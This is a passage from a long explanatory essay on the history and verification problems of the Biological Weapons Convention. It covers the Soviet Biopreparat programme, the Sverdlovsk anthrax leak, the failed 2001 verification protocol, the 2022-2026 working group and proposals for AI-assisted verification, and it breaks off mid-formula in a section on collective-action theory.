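In Sudan's civil war, the inspectorate has done even less. In 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania used the consultation procedure to ask Sudan about reports that its forces had used chemical weapons. Sudan replied, and the governments began a dialogue under the Executive Council. By March 2026 the OPCW had received no request that it considered well enough supported to act on, and it has no authority to open an investigation on its own initiative.

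## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

The inspectors of the Chemical Weapons Convention often lack the authority to settle an accusation. The Biological Weapons Convention, concluded about twenty years earlier, has no inspectors. Its negotiators knowingly left them out, for reasons that made sense at the time. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme ever known.

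### Britain separates germs from gas

Until 1968 diplomats usually treated gas and germs as one subject, as the Geneva Protocol had. On 6 August that year Britain submitted a working paper on germ warfare to the disarmament conference in Geneva, according to CBW Events' document catalogue, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. The paper proposed dealing with germs first. Robinson (2008), in *Bringing the CBW Conventions Closer Together*, calls the reasons for this "still not entirely clear". One likely reason is that armies had used gas on a huge scale and several still kept it for retaliation, while few had war plans that depended on germs. The Soviet Union and others objected that a separate treaty on germs would make chemical weapons look more acceptable.

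Britain admitted from the start that verification in the usual sense was impossible, because the same laboratory can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. It proposed that complaints be investigated instead. Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, presented a full draft on 10 July 1969 and told Parliament that it would ban production and possession as well as use, as Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* records. Under the draft, a country that believed it had been attacked with biological weapons could ask the United Nations Secretary-General to investigate. Britain attached a draft Security Council resolution, which CBW Events also lists, to give the Secretary-General standing authority to investigate. Once the Council had passed it, no permanent member could have blocked the start of an investigation into an attack.

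### Why the United States gave up its weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Vietnam War had drawn attention to the subject. Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review that April because he expected public criticism to grow, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, Wampler's (2001) guide to the declassified papers.

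The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a former colleague of Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, sent him studies arguing that biological weapons were risky and of little use. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they cannot stop an advancing army, and the wind can carry them back over the troops who released them. The United States could also deter a biological attack with its thousands of nuclear weapons, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would respond to such an attack with them.

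Meselson also worried that American research was drawing other countries' attention to biological weapons, which were a cheaper way to kill large numbers of people than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that few countries could afford them, which suited the United States. A country that already had a nuclear arsenal therefore had little to gain from biological weapons and a lot to lose if other countries acquired them.

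Nixon's order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), suggests that military value weighed heavily. It gave up biological weapons entirely but kept chemical weapons for retaliation. The public disliked both, but generals could see a use for gas. Nixon also had political motives, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. He wanted credit for an achievement his predecessor had missed, and he meant the announcement to help persuade the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had signed in 1925 but not ratified.

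The order endorsed the principles of the British draft and required the CIA to keep watching other countries' programmes. It limited American work to defence, but allowed research into "offensive aspects" of germs when needed to work out what to defend against. An outsider would struggle to tell such research from preparation for an attack. In February 1970 Nixon also gave up toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

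A Senate committee found in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins despite President Nixon's order to destroy them. The stock was tiny compared with what the Soviet Union was building, but it showed that even a president could not be certain that his own government was complying.

### A treaty on Soviet terms

After the renunciation, the United States gave up little by accepting a treaty without inspections, since it was abandoning the weapons anyway. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections because it regarded foreign inspectors as spies. It had also refused them in the missile talks.

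Moscow at first insisted on a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons, then accepted a separate biological ban in March 1971. According to Renaudin's *The International Settlement of Disputes in the Biological Weapons Convention*, American and Soviet diplomats weakened the British text in private talks and removed its ban on use. They also dropped its provision for investigations by the Secretary-General. Britain refused to sponsor the resulting text in August 1971 and then proposed changes with Canada, according to newspaper headlines in the CBW Events catalogue.

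Losing the investigations mattered more than losing the ban on use. The Geneva Protocol already covered use, and a country can hardly use a weapon without possessing it, but without the investigations, complaints of every kind had to go to the Security Council.

The General Assembly approved the treaty on 16 December 1971 with no votes against, and France abstained. Eighty countries signed it on 10 April 1972, and it came into force on 26 March 1975. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union became its depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and handle the paperwork.

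### What the treaty has instead of inspectors

Article I bans germs and toxins by purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention later did for chemicals. A party may not have them in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or have weapons or equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. Britain had worked towards this wording in successive drafts. One revision, which CBW Events reproduces, added toxins and replaced "no independent peaceful justification" with a simpler test.

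Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a vaccine manufacturer may keep the bacteria that cause anthrax. The convention sets no numerical limit on the amount and does not require the manufacturer to report how much it has. An inspector at a chemical plant can compare the contents of a tank with a declared figure, but the Biological Weapons Convention provides for neither inspections nor declared quantities. Article II gives a new party nine months to destroy its weapons or convert them to peaceful use, but does not require anyone to witness the destruction.

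Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent these activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. This makes governments responsible for private companies and individuals, although many were slow to act. The United States did not pass a criminal law for this purpose until 1990. National laws do not help when the government itself is breaking the treaty.

Article V requires the parties to consult and cooperate on any problem with the treaty, including suspected breaches, according to *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). But the article does not say how to consult. In 1980 the parties agreed on the idea of a consultative meeting of experts, and they worked out procedures in 1986 and 1991, according to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022). A government now sends its request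 to the depositaries, which organise the meeting.

Cuba made the first such request in 1997, and United Nations (2004) lists it among past compliance concerns. Cuba alleged that an American aircraft had released crop-eating insects over Cuban territory, which the United States denied. The parties met and exchanged papers, but the British diplomat who chaired the meeting reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion.

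Article VI allows a party to complain to the Security Council with whatever evidence it has. If the Council opens an investigation, all parties must cooperate, but they have never worked out in detail how this would operate, according to *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018). Each of the three depositaries can also veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

Russia used both procedures in 2022. It claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were breaking the convention, and presented documents that its troops had supposedly captured there. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, describes these claims as the escalation of a disinformation campaign that was already about ten years old. The parties met that September but did not reach agreement. In November Russia asked the Security Council to set up a commission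 of inquiry, but only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against and ten members abstained, so the proposal would have failed even without a veto. The outcome probably reflected the weakness of Russia's case, but the convention had no impartial inspectorate that could have cleared the accused governments.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union already had military biological laboratories when it signed the convention. In 1973, soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Its institutes officially worked on medicines, vaccines and other peaceful products, but they secretly developed weapons for the armed forces, which still had their own laboratories.

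Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people, according to Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), a former deputy director. Nobody has published a full official account to check this figure against. Hoffman (2010) explains in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* that Biopreparat's factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made tonnes of anthrax if Moscow had ordered it. Civilian institutes were useful cover because a country the size of the Soviet Union needed vaccines and antibiotics.

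Soviet officials also suspected that the United States had never stopped its own programme. Wampler thinks the revelations about the CIA's stock probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. But they came in 1975, two years after Moscow founded Biopreparat, so they may have hardened attitudes but cannot explain why it began.

### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. A military laboratory called Compound 19 stood just upwind of the affected district.

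A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt published the first report that October, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Early accounts put the death toll at a thousand or more. American analysts went back through that spring's satellite images and intercepted signals and found signs of roadblocks, decontamination lorries and a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

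In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* argued that so many victims implied more germs than a peaceful purpose would need, which was the convention's own test. It concluded that there was a high probability that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident had involved weapons stocks, but thought the evidence too weak to show that anyone was still producing them there.

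The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax was common in the region's livestock, and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. The CIA asked Meselson to review the evidence, and the American explanation did not convince him. Analysts thought some victims had breathed in the germs and others had later eaten infected meat, but Meselson saw no evidence of the intestinal anthrax that infected meat would cause. He had also helped discredit another American accusation, that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were using a toxin called "yellow rain". In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States, and the following year he told the Senate that the evidence supported their account.

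He changed his mind after Russia let him bring a team to the city in 1992. Autopsy samples showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died further along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Former workers in the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

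The American analysts were right about the source but partly wrong about the disease. They assumed that deaths spread over nearly two months must have had two causes, but inhaled anthrax can take weeks to make someone ill. Meselson had reasonable grounds for his doubts, but without access to the city he ended up defending a cover story. Even after he accepted that the germs had come from the laboratory, he estimated that less than a gram had escaped, which left open the possibility of defensive research. American weapons experts thought that pounds must have escaped. Whether the convention bans a stock of germs depends on its purpose and quantity, so a leak did not by itself prove a breach.

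*Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) reports that the American government had told Congress every year since 1984 that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention. The United States never complained to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation.

### Defectors and an admission

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a programme far larger than Western governments had imagined. The Soviet leadership knew what he could reveal and argued over how much to admit. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict years of official denials, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the idea the next day.

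The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. Hoffman, who published these papers, concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to foreigners, and that it is unclear how much Gorbachev had known before then. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

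The denials ended after the Soviet Union broke up. Boris Yeltsin, the new president of Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President Bush privately that the American accusations were true. In April he issued a decree banning biological work that violated the convention. In May he described his conversation with Bush in an interview, including the words "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush."

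Not everyone in his government agreed with him. In 1998 a general in the defence ministry's biological protection department still denied that the laboratory had caused the deaths.

### Three governments inspect each other

Western visits had begun before Yeltsin's admission. In January 1991 a joint American and British team went to four Biopreparat institutes, after long negotiations that gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare false explanations. Officials kept the visitors out of some laboratories, claiming that the rooms were under quarantine. At one institute, scientists admitted working on smallpox, but their superiors then contradicted them. A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. It found the remains of the programme Nixon had ended and claimed that the United States could easily restart it.

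In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on wider access to biological sites. According to the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), American and British experts could visit any non-military biological site in Russia at any time. They could take samples, interview staff and record what they saw, but had to respect commercial secrets. Russia would then receive comparable access to American and British sites. A working group would arrange visits to military laboratories on the same basis.

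American and British teams visited two Russian sites in October 1993 and two more in January 1994, according to Hansard. They found production halls protected against attack, test chambers for airborne germs and space for weapon-filling machines. None of this was a weapon, but it made little sense in a civilian factory and supported Pasechnik's account. Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors.

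The visitors still saw only part of the programme. Several of the institutes shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, and Russia counted each organisation as a separate site, so inspecting the building next door would have used up another visit. The process also never extended to the military laboratories, which mattered most.

Reciprocity also caused trouble. It had encouraged good behaviour in the missile treaties because both sides had missiles to count. Here the United States and Britain wanted to investigate a specific suspicion, and Russia responded by asking to search Western drug companies. In February 1994 a Russian team visited two sites belonging to the American drug company Pfizer, which was worried about its trade secrets and agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The visits probably revealed nothing of commercial value, but they alarmed the American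 drug industry and helped lead it to oppose verification of the convention later.

The three governments met in London and Moscow in 1994 to discuss rules for visiting military sites. Britain and the United States gave confidential accounts of their old weapons programmes. Russia's eventual account fell far short of what they had expected. The process gradually ended as Britain and the United States turned to other business with Russia, including the security of its nuclear weapons. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans did not answer.

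These conditions were unusually favourable. Only three governments had to agree, the Russian president had already admitted the breach, and two defectors had told the inspectors where to look. The three governments learned far more than the convention's full membership ever had. But the small group could not make the Russian armed forces open their laboratories, and involving fewer countries did not make it easier to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant. Western governments also gave up before they had used all their leverage, so the failure does not prove that a more determined effort would also have failed.

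### Was the ban worth having?

The case that an unverified ban is worthless starts with the Soviet programme, which grew after the treaty. Iraq had signed but not ratified the convention when it built biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, and South Africa, a full party, had a secret programme in the 1980s. A British statement from the 1990s, published by the Acronym Institute, described the Soviet and Iraqi cases as overturning "comfortable assumptions". Defectors, a lost war and a change of government exposed the programmes, rather than the convention's own procedures.

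The opposing argument is that the treaty created a norm, a shared expectation that no respectable country has these weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention* calls the norm strong, and it is at least widespread, since nearly every state has joined the treaty. *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2002) warned that a single hostile use, especially by a major state, could destroy the norm. No government today claims a right to biological weapons, whereas nine have nuclear weapons and most of them defend having them.

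The treaty achieved less than its number of parties suggests. Most of them never wanted biological weapons, for much the same reasons that Nixon gave them up before the treaty existed. Without inspections, nobody can be sure that all of them have complied. The Soviet case is better evidence for the norm. Moscow built an elaborate civilian cover because open possession would have been a scandal. The convention also gave Western ambassadors a legal basis for their protest in 1990 and gave Yeltsin a law to enforce against his own generals. But these effects came after the programme had been running for well over a decade.

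The record therefore suggests that a ban without verification can hold back governments that see little use for a weapon, and that it discourages any government from keeping one openly. It gives almost no protection against a powerful government that wants the weapon and can hide its programme. It also leaves honest governments with no accepted way to prove that they are complying. The State Department has reported every year since 2021 that it believes Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes. Both deny it, and Russia makes similar accusations against the United States. No inspectorate can visit any of the laboratories to check.

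## Attempts since 1991 to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention

In September 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention held a review conference and asked whether the treaty could be verified. The Cold War was ending, the chemical weapons talks were close to a result, and American and British visitors had toured four Soviet institutes that January. Thirty-five years later the convention still has no inspectors, though its parties have provisionally agreed to set up another group to discuss verification.

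### Twenty-one possible measures

The conference assigned the question to a group of government experts called VEREX, short for "verification experts". The group met four times in Geneva in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. It could assess techniques but had no mandate to design a treaty. The experts settled on 21 possible measures. *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023) lists them by type.

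| Where | Type | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the site | Monitoring of information | Reading scientific publications; reading national laws; collecting data on transfers and production; sharing information between governments |
| Away from the site | Exchange of data | Declarations; notifications |
| Away from the site | Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; sensors on the ground |
| Away from the site | Inspection from outside | Sampling; observation; auditing |
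| On the site | Exchange visits | Visits under international arrangements |
| On the site | Inspection | Interviews; visual inspection; identifying key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examination |
| On the site | Continuous monitoring | By instruments; by resident staff |

The experts judged each measure by what it would reveal, whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what it would cost and how much it would endanger trade secrets. Every measure had gaps. For example, satellite images cannot show what is inside a fermenter, and testing a sample of bacteria does not show their intended use.

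The experts also assessed five combinations of measures. One consisted of declarations, information shared between governments and a visual inspection. Suppose a factory declares that it makes animal vaccine in a 500-litre fermenter. The declaration proves little by itself. But if an inspector then finds a 20,000-litre fermenter, which would not be suspicious without the declaration, the inspector can ask the owner to explain the discrepancy. Not every combination helped, and in some cases the measures' weaknesses made each other worse.

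The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) concluded that no single measure could settle whether a party was complying, but that some of the measures would strengthen the convention. The participating governments had to adopt the report by consensus, so its wording is cautious enough that both supporters and opponents of inspections can quote it. Many of the measures required an agreed list of germs and toxins, which the experts found hard to draw up and did not finish.

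United Nations inspectors in Iraq soon showed that several measures used together could expose a hidden weapons programme. Iraq denied having made biological weapons, but the inspectors learned from suppliers that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. This was far more than its hospitals could have used, and about 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin. The inspectors had relied on trade data, audits, interviews and site visits, all of which are on the VEREX list. But Iraq had just lost a war, the Security Council had given the inspectors powers that no government would accept in a treaty, and they still needed four years to get the admission.

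### Trial visits

Some governments tested inspections on their own industries. The Netherlands and Canada jointly ran a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held a practice inspection at a pilot plant for making drugs. The three countries told the other experts that giving inspectors access had not compromised commercial secrets. The group still thought that protecting such secrets would need more work before every government could agree.

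Two visits are weak evidence, especially since the hosts had volunteered and the visitors were allies or fellow citizens with little interest in copying a manufacturing process. But the result matches what British officials had found when they practised for the chemical treaty.

The experts' summary of the trials gives no result for false alarms, and two visits were too few to measure how often they occur. Even if neither visit had raised a false suspicion, the true rate could have been as high as about 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

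The false-alarm rate matters because almost every plant is legitimate. Suppose a country has 1,000 legitimate plants and one that makes weapons, and an inspection raises suspicion at 90 per cent of weapons plants and 2 per cent of legitimate ones. Inspecting all of them would produce about 20 false alarms and probably one true one. Some false alarms would have natural causes. Anthrax spores survive for decades in soil, so an inspector could find them near a plant that had never handled anthrax.

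### The draft protocol

The parties met again in September 1994 and set up an Ad Hoc Group to draft a protocol, a legally binding addition to the convention. The United States was in favour. President Bill Clinton had already promised to promote more openness about sites that could have weapons uses, according to FAS's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1993), and the American proposal for the talks included short-notice, on-site measures. The group's mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, called for measures that were reliable, cost-effective and as unintrusive as possible. The delegates spent six and a half years trying to balance these aims.

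From 1997 the negotiators worked on a shared text with square brackets around every disputed passage. By the end it had 1,100 pairs of brackets. In the spring of 2001 Tóth, who also chaired these talks, offered a 218-page compromise text instead.

Tóth's text would have required each party to declare every year any site that met at least one of six conditions, such as doing biodefence work or working with listed germs. International staff would have chosen some of these sites at random for "transparency visits", which were meant to keep declarations accurate. If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, an exchange of letters would have come first, then a meeting and, if necessary, a clarification visit. A party could also have invited a visit to get technical help.

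Serious accusations would have led to either a field investigation, at a place where someone might have used a biological weapon, or a facility investigation, at a suspect laboratory or factory.

Pearson, Dando and Sims expected the protocol's declarations to be much lighter than those under the Chemical Weapons Convention (*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, 2001).

| | Draft biological protocol of 2001 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
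|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Tens of sites in a typical European country; no commercial secrets | Every plant above the thresholds, with amounts for the listed chemicals |
| Routine visits | Infrequent, at randomly chosen sites, to encourage accurate declarations | About 200 industry inspections a year, to check declarations and look for banned chemicals |
| Doubts about a declaration | Letters, then a meeting, then a clarification visit | Questions to the government, then the Executive Council |
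| Accusations | Field and facility investigations | Investigations of alleged use; challenge inspections |
| Organisation | A new body modelled on the OPCW | OPCW |

Chemical inspectors rely on comparing stocks with records, but visitors under the protocol could not have relied on this method, because a few grams of bacteria can grow into a new batch within days.

### Washington says no

In statements on 23 and 24 July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 governments in the talks supported Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson and colleagues. The next day the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support it, even with changes. His speech appears in full in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

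Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would fail to detect cheating. He said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and that they changed too often for any list to stay accurate. The ingredients of chemical weapons, by contrast, came from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Declarations under the protocol would cover an almost random selection of biological sites, and visitors would see only a random sample of those.

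Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 50 of them and receives three visits a year. If a weapons programme is equally likely to be at any of the 10,000, the chance that visitors reach it in a given year is 3 in 10,000. A cheating government would reduce that chance further by choosing a site it did not have to declare.

The protocol's supporters wanted random visits to make a government considering a weapons programme less sure that it could keep the programme secret. They did not expect the visits to find a hidden laboratory. A state with an organisation the size of Biopreparat would have had to either declare many of its institutes and deceive the visitors, or leave them out and risk a demand for an investigation. A state with a small programme would have faced a much lower risk of exposure.

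Pearson and colleagues also objected to Mahley's standard of comparison. They compared the draft with the existing convention, which provided for no visits or facility investigations, and found the draft clearly better. Mahley asked whether it would catch or deter a determined cheat, and he thought that even the most intrusive inspections would not give accurate and complete information. Both views could be right, so the case for the draft depended largely on whether weak inspections would do harm.

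Mahley argued that declarations and visits would expose the secrets of the United States' biodefence programme, the largest that any participant had described. He also thought the exceptions in the draft would let a cheating state hide work at sites it did not have to declare. A visitor to a drug company could estimate its market from the size of its tanks, or learn an efficient production method from the way it arranged ordinary equipment. A company that hid everything from visitors might look guilty, and a rival could exploit the suspicion.

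American biodefence was also sensitive because the protocol would have given other governments a way to ask about projects they might not have considered defensive or legal. That September, The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials described the projects as defensive and legal.

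Chemical companies had also feared for their trade secrets during the chemical talks, but they came to support a treaty that protected secrets through managed access. Its inspectors had been visiting plants for four years when Mahley spoke. This precedent is a good answer to the worry about secrets, but a weaker answer to the worry that inspectors would miss cheats, since chemical inspectors can at least check quantities. The two industries also had different interests. American chemical companies expected to lose exports if their government stayed out of the chemical treaty, while drug companies saw mainly drawbacks in the protocol and remembered the Russian visit to Pfizer.

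Pearson and colleagues called the American position illogical, partly because Washington had helped to write the group's mandate. Mahley said American objections dated from 1995, but the United States had submitted only 16 of more than 450 working papers, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. The number of papers is a poor measure of how often a delegation objected, and Pearson and colleagues acknowledged that Washington had frequently asked for weaker provisions. A July 1998 statement is stronger evidence against Mahley's claim, because in it the United States and 28 other governments endorsed a system of declarations, visits and investigations, the type of system he now said could not work for biology. Since then, a new president had taken office and a policy review had recommended rejecting the text, as the Arms Control Association reported at the time.

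The talks might have failed anyway. At least one delegation wanted parties to the protocol to dissolve their separate export control groups. The United States would never have agreed to this, because it relied on the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls on germs, chemicals and related equipment. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the parties suspended that year's review conference for twelve months. When they met again, they agreed only to hold annual discussions.

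### What the convention has instead

The parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and they widened the exchange in 1991. In these confidence-building returns, governments describe subjects including their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and past weapons work. By December 2025, parties had submitted 117 returns for that year, a record for the sixth year in a row, according to CBW Events (2025). That is about 62 per cent of the 189 parties.

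Nobody verifies the returns, so a record number shows that more governments are taking part but not whether they are telling the truth. The Soviet Union filed returns in the late 1980s while Biopreparat was still making weapons. A false return can still be useful if a defector or a satellite photograph later contradicts it, because the government then has to explain a specific lie.

The returns go to the convention's Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which also organises meetings but has no authority to judge whether a party is complying. The unit opened with three staff and received a fourth post in 2022, while the OPCW employs around 500 people.

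The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack with biological or chemical weapons. The General Assembly gave the office this role in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it in 1988. This restored part of what Britain had proposed in 1969. Any UN member can ask for an investigation, and no permanent member of the Council can veto its start. The UN has no standing team of investigators and would draw on experts and laboratories nominated by governments. It used the procedure to investigate chemical attacks in Syria in 2013, but has never used it for a biological attack.

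This power covers use but not production or stockpiling, and investigators need the consent of the country they want to visit. It would not have helped at Sverdlovsk in 1979, where an accident caused the deaths and the Soviet government would have kept investigators out.

### The working group of 2022

In December 2022 the parties set up a working group with 60 days of meetings over four years. Its mandate lists seven topics, including verification, scientific developments and help for poorer countries. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group, said the decision had broken a "21-year-old deadlock". The group works by consensus, so any one party can block its report.

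The conference had hoped for a result by the end of 2025, but by then delegates had agreed on only about half of the draft (CBW Events, 2025). After the August 2026 session they had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group is further from success than this figure suggests, because every agreed passage is provisional until delegates accept the whole report, and the remaining text contains the oldest disputes.

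The draft would do very little about verification. It would have the 2027 review conference set up another group, open to all parties, to discuss compliance and verification. Even so, delegates have argued about what that group may discuss. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States wanted it to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted it to cover more of the treaty. Some insisted on including Article X, on peaceful cooperation, and its inclusion would let them complain about refused exports. Delegates also disagreed over whether every verification measure had to be legally binding. By the end of August they had agreed on most of the new group's list of topics.

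Exports may be the hardest subject. Importing countries want a way to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, and exporting countries want to keep the final decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also lists this among the most contested issues. The dispute is sharper over sanctions, since Iran and Russia are under many of them.

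Delegates also disagree about who may pay into the draft's fund for helping countries with peaceful biology. In August the United States objected to contributions from bodies that are not parties, such as the European Union. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute separately if the EU could not. A further dispute is whether the annual meeting of parties may take decisions or must leave them to the review conference, which meets every five years.

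Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, names Iran and Russia as the two countries that have objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority support the draft's general direction. In his daily accounts from August, he also describes the United States as alone in disagreeing with other delegations over the fund and the wording on how to select scientific experts.

### Verification by AI

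President Trump promised the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention. He said it would also pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but he did not explain how the system would work.

AI would be most useful for the measures on the VEREX list that require no visit. It could read scientific papers in every language, compare customs records from dozens of countries and look for new construction in satellite photographs. This would answer part of Mahley's objection, because software could cover tens of thousands of sites, which is too many for a team of inspectors. An AI system might also have detected Iraq's purchases of growth medium sooner if the suppliers' governments had shared their records.

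The system could not analyse data that a government had hidden, and it would still have to infer the purpose of equipment that also has ordinary uses. It would also raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of 10,000 innocent sites, clearing those 200 sites would require visits, which the convention does not provide for.

Russia and Iran also have little reason to trust an accusation based on American software and intelligence. An international body could run the system on shared data and let every party examine its methods, but it would need far more staff than the current support unit, and governments would have to agree to supply the data.

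Diplomats in Geneva have also discussed AI as a threat. When the August session opened, the group's chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, referred to recent reports that AI had helped design viruses unknown in nature.

### The last session

The working group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. On the opening day, delegates had not yet agreed on their report. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned them in a video message that AI and other technologies were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain, and urged them to agree on the report that week.

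If they agree, the review conference in 2027 can set up a scientific advisory body, a mechanism for cooperation and the new group on verification. Bencini fears that the process will collapse if they fail, and that years of work will be lost. Some delegates have wondered whether to work through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. The protocol has no article on peaceful cooperation, so they could avoid the quarrel over exports, but it does not cover secret stockpiles.

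## How far the number of holders explains the treaties

The biological and chemical bans have almost the same number of parties, 189 and 193, but only the chemical ban has inspectors. This counts against a familiar explanation of why arms control treaties differ, which is the number of states involved. On this account, a few holders of a weapon can trade deep cuts with one another and check compliance themselves, while many holders need one set of rules for everyone and a central body to apply it. Chayes (2021) describes part of this pattern in *Arms Control and Verification*: each side of a bilateral treaty does its own verification, while the parties to a multilateral treaty tend to rely on an outside organisation.

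### Why small groups cooperate more easily

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) applies to governments an explanation from the economist Mancur Olson, who asked when members of a group will pay for something that benefits all of them, including those who pay nothing. If the benefit is worth *V* to the whole group and costs *C*, a member who receives a fraction *F* of it will pay the full cost alone when *F* × *V* is greater than *C*. Suppose *V* is 100 and *C* is 30. A member with 40 per cent of the benefit receives 40 and will pay. In a group of ten equal members, each receives only 10, so nobody will pay alone. A group is therefore more likely to get the benefit if it is small or if one member receives a large share.

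Oye gives three reasons why larger numbers make cooperation harder. Finding a deal that suits everyone takes more work. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that is short-sighted, too weak at home to keep its promises, or unable to tell whether others are keeping theirs. Punishment is harder too, because a state that abandons the deal in response to one cheater also hurts everyone who kept to it.

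Governments can respond by creating common rules and punishing violators together, or by reducing the number of states involved. Oye points out that building common institutions itself takes a lot of cooperation, while smaller deals bring smaller gains and often leave outsiders worse off. A small group cannot handle some problems at all. For example, a single supplier that breaks an embargo can sell the target the technology all the others are withholding.

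*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) turned this kind of reasoning into predictions about treaties. It distinguishes the number of states an issue affects from a treaty's membership, which negotiators choose. It predicts that states will centralise more tasks when an issue affects more states, partly because one organisation can replace many separate dealings. The 193 parties to the chemical ban form 193 × 192 ÷ 2 = 18,528 pairs. If every party inspected every other once a year, they would make 37,056 visits, whereas the OPCW made 200 industry inspections in 2025.

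Koremenos and colleagues also expect individual states to lose control as numbers grow, because a large group with vetoes would rarely decide anything. They call their predictions conjectures, and each assumes that everything else stays the same. The number of states is only one of their reasons for a central body, along with uncertainty about whether states are complying and a strong temptation to cheat.

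### The smallest group that gains

A treaty can work even if some states don't join. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied choices in which each person prefers not to hold back, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back. He defined *k* as the smallest number of people who gain by holding back together even if no one else does.

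For illustration, suppose that restraint costs a state 5 and that each other member's restraint is worth 2 to it. In a group of *k* members, each gains

2 × (*k* − 1) − 5

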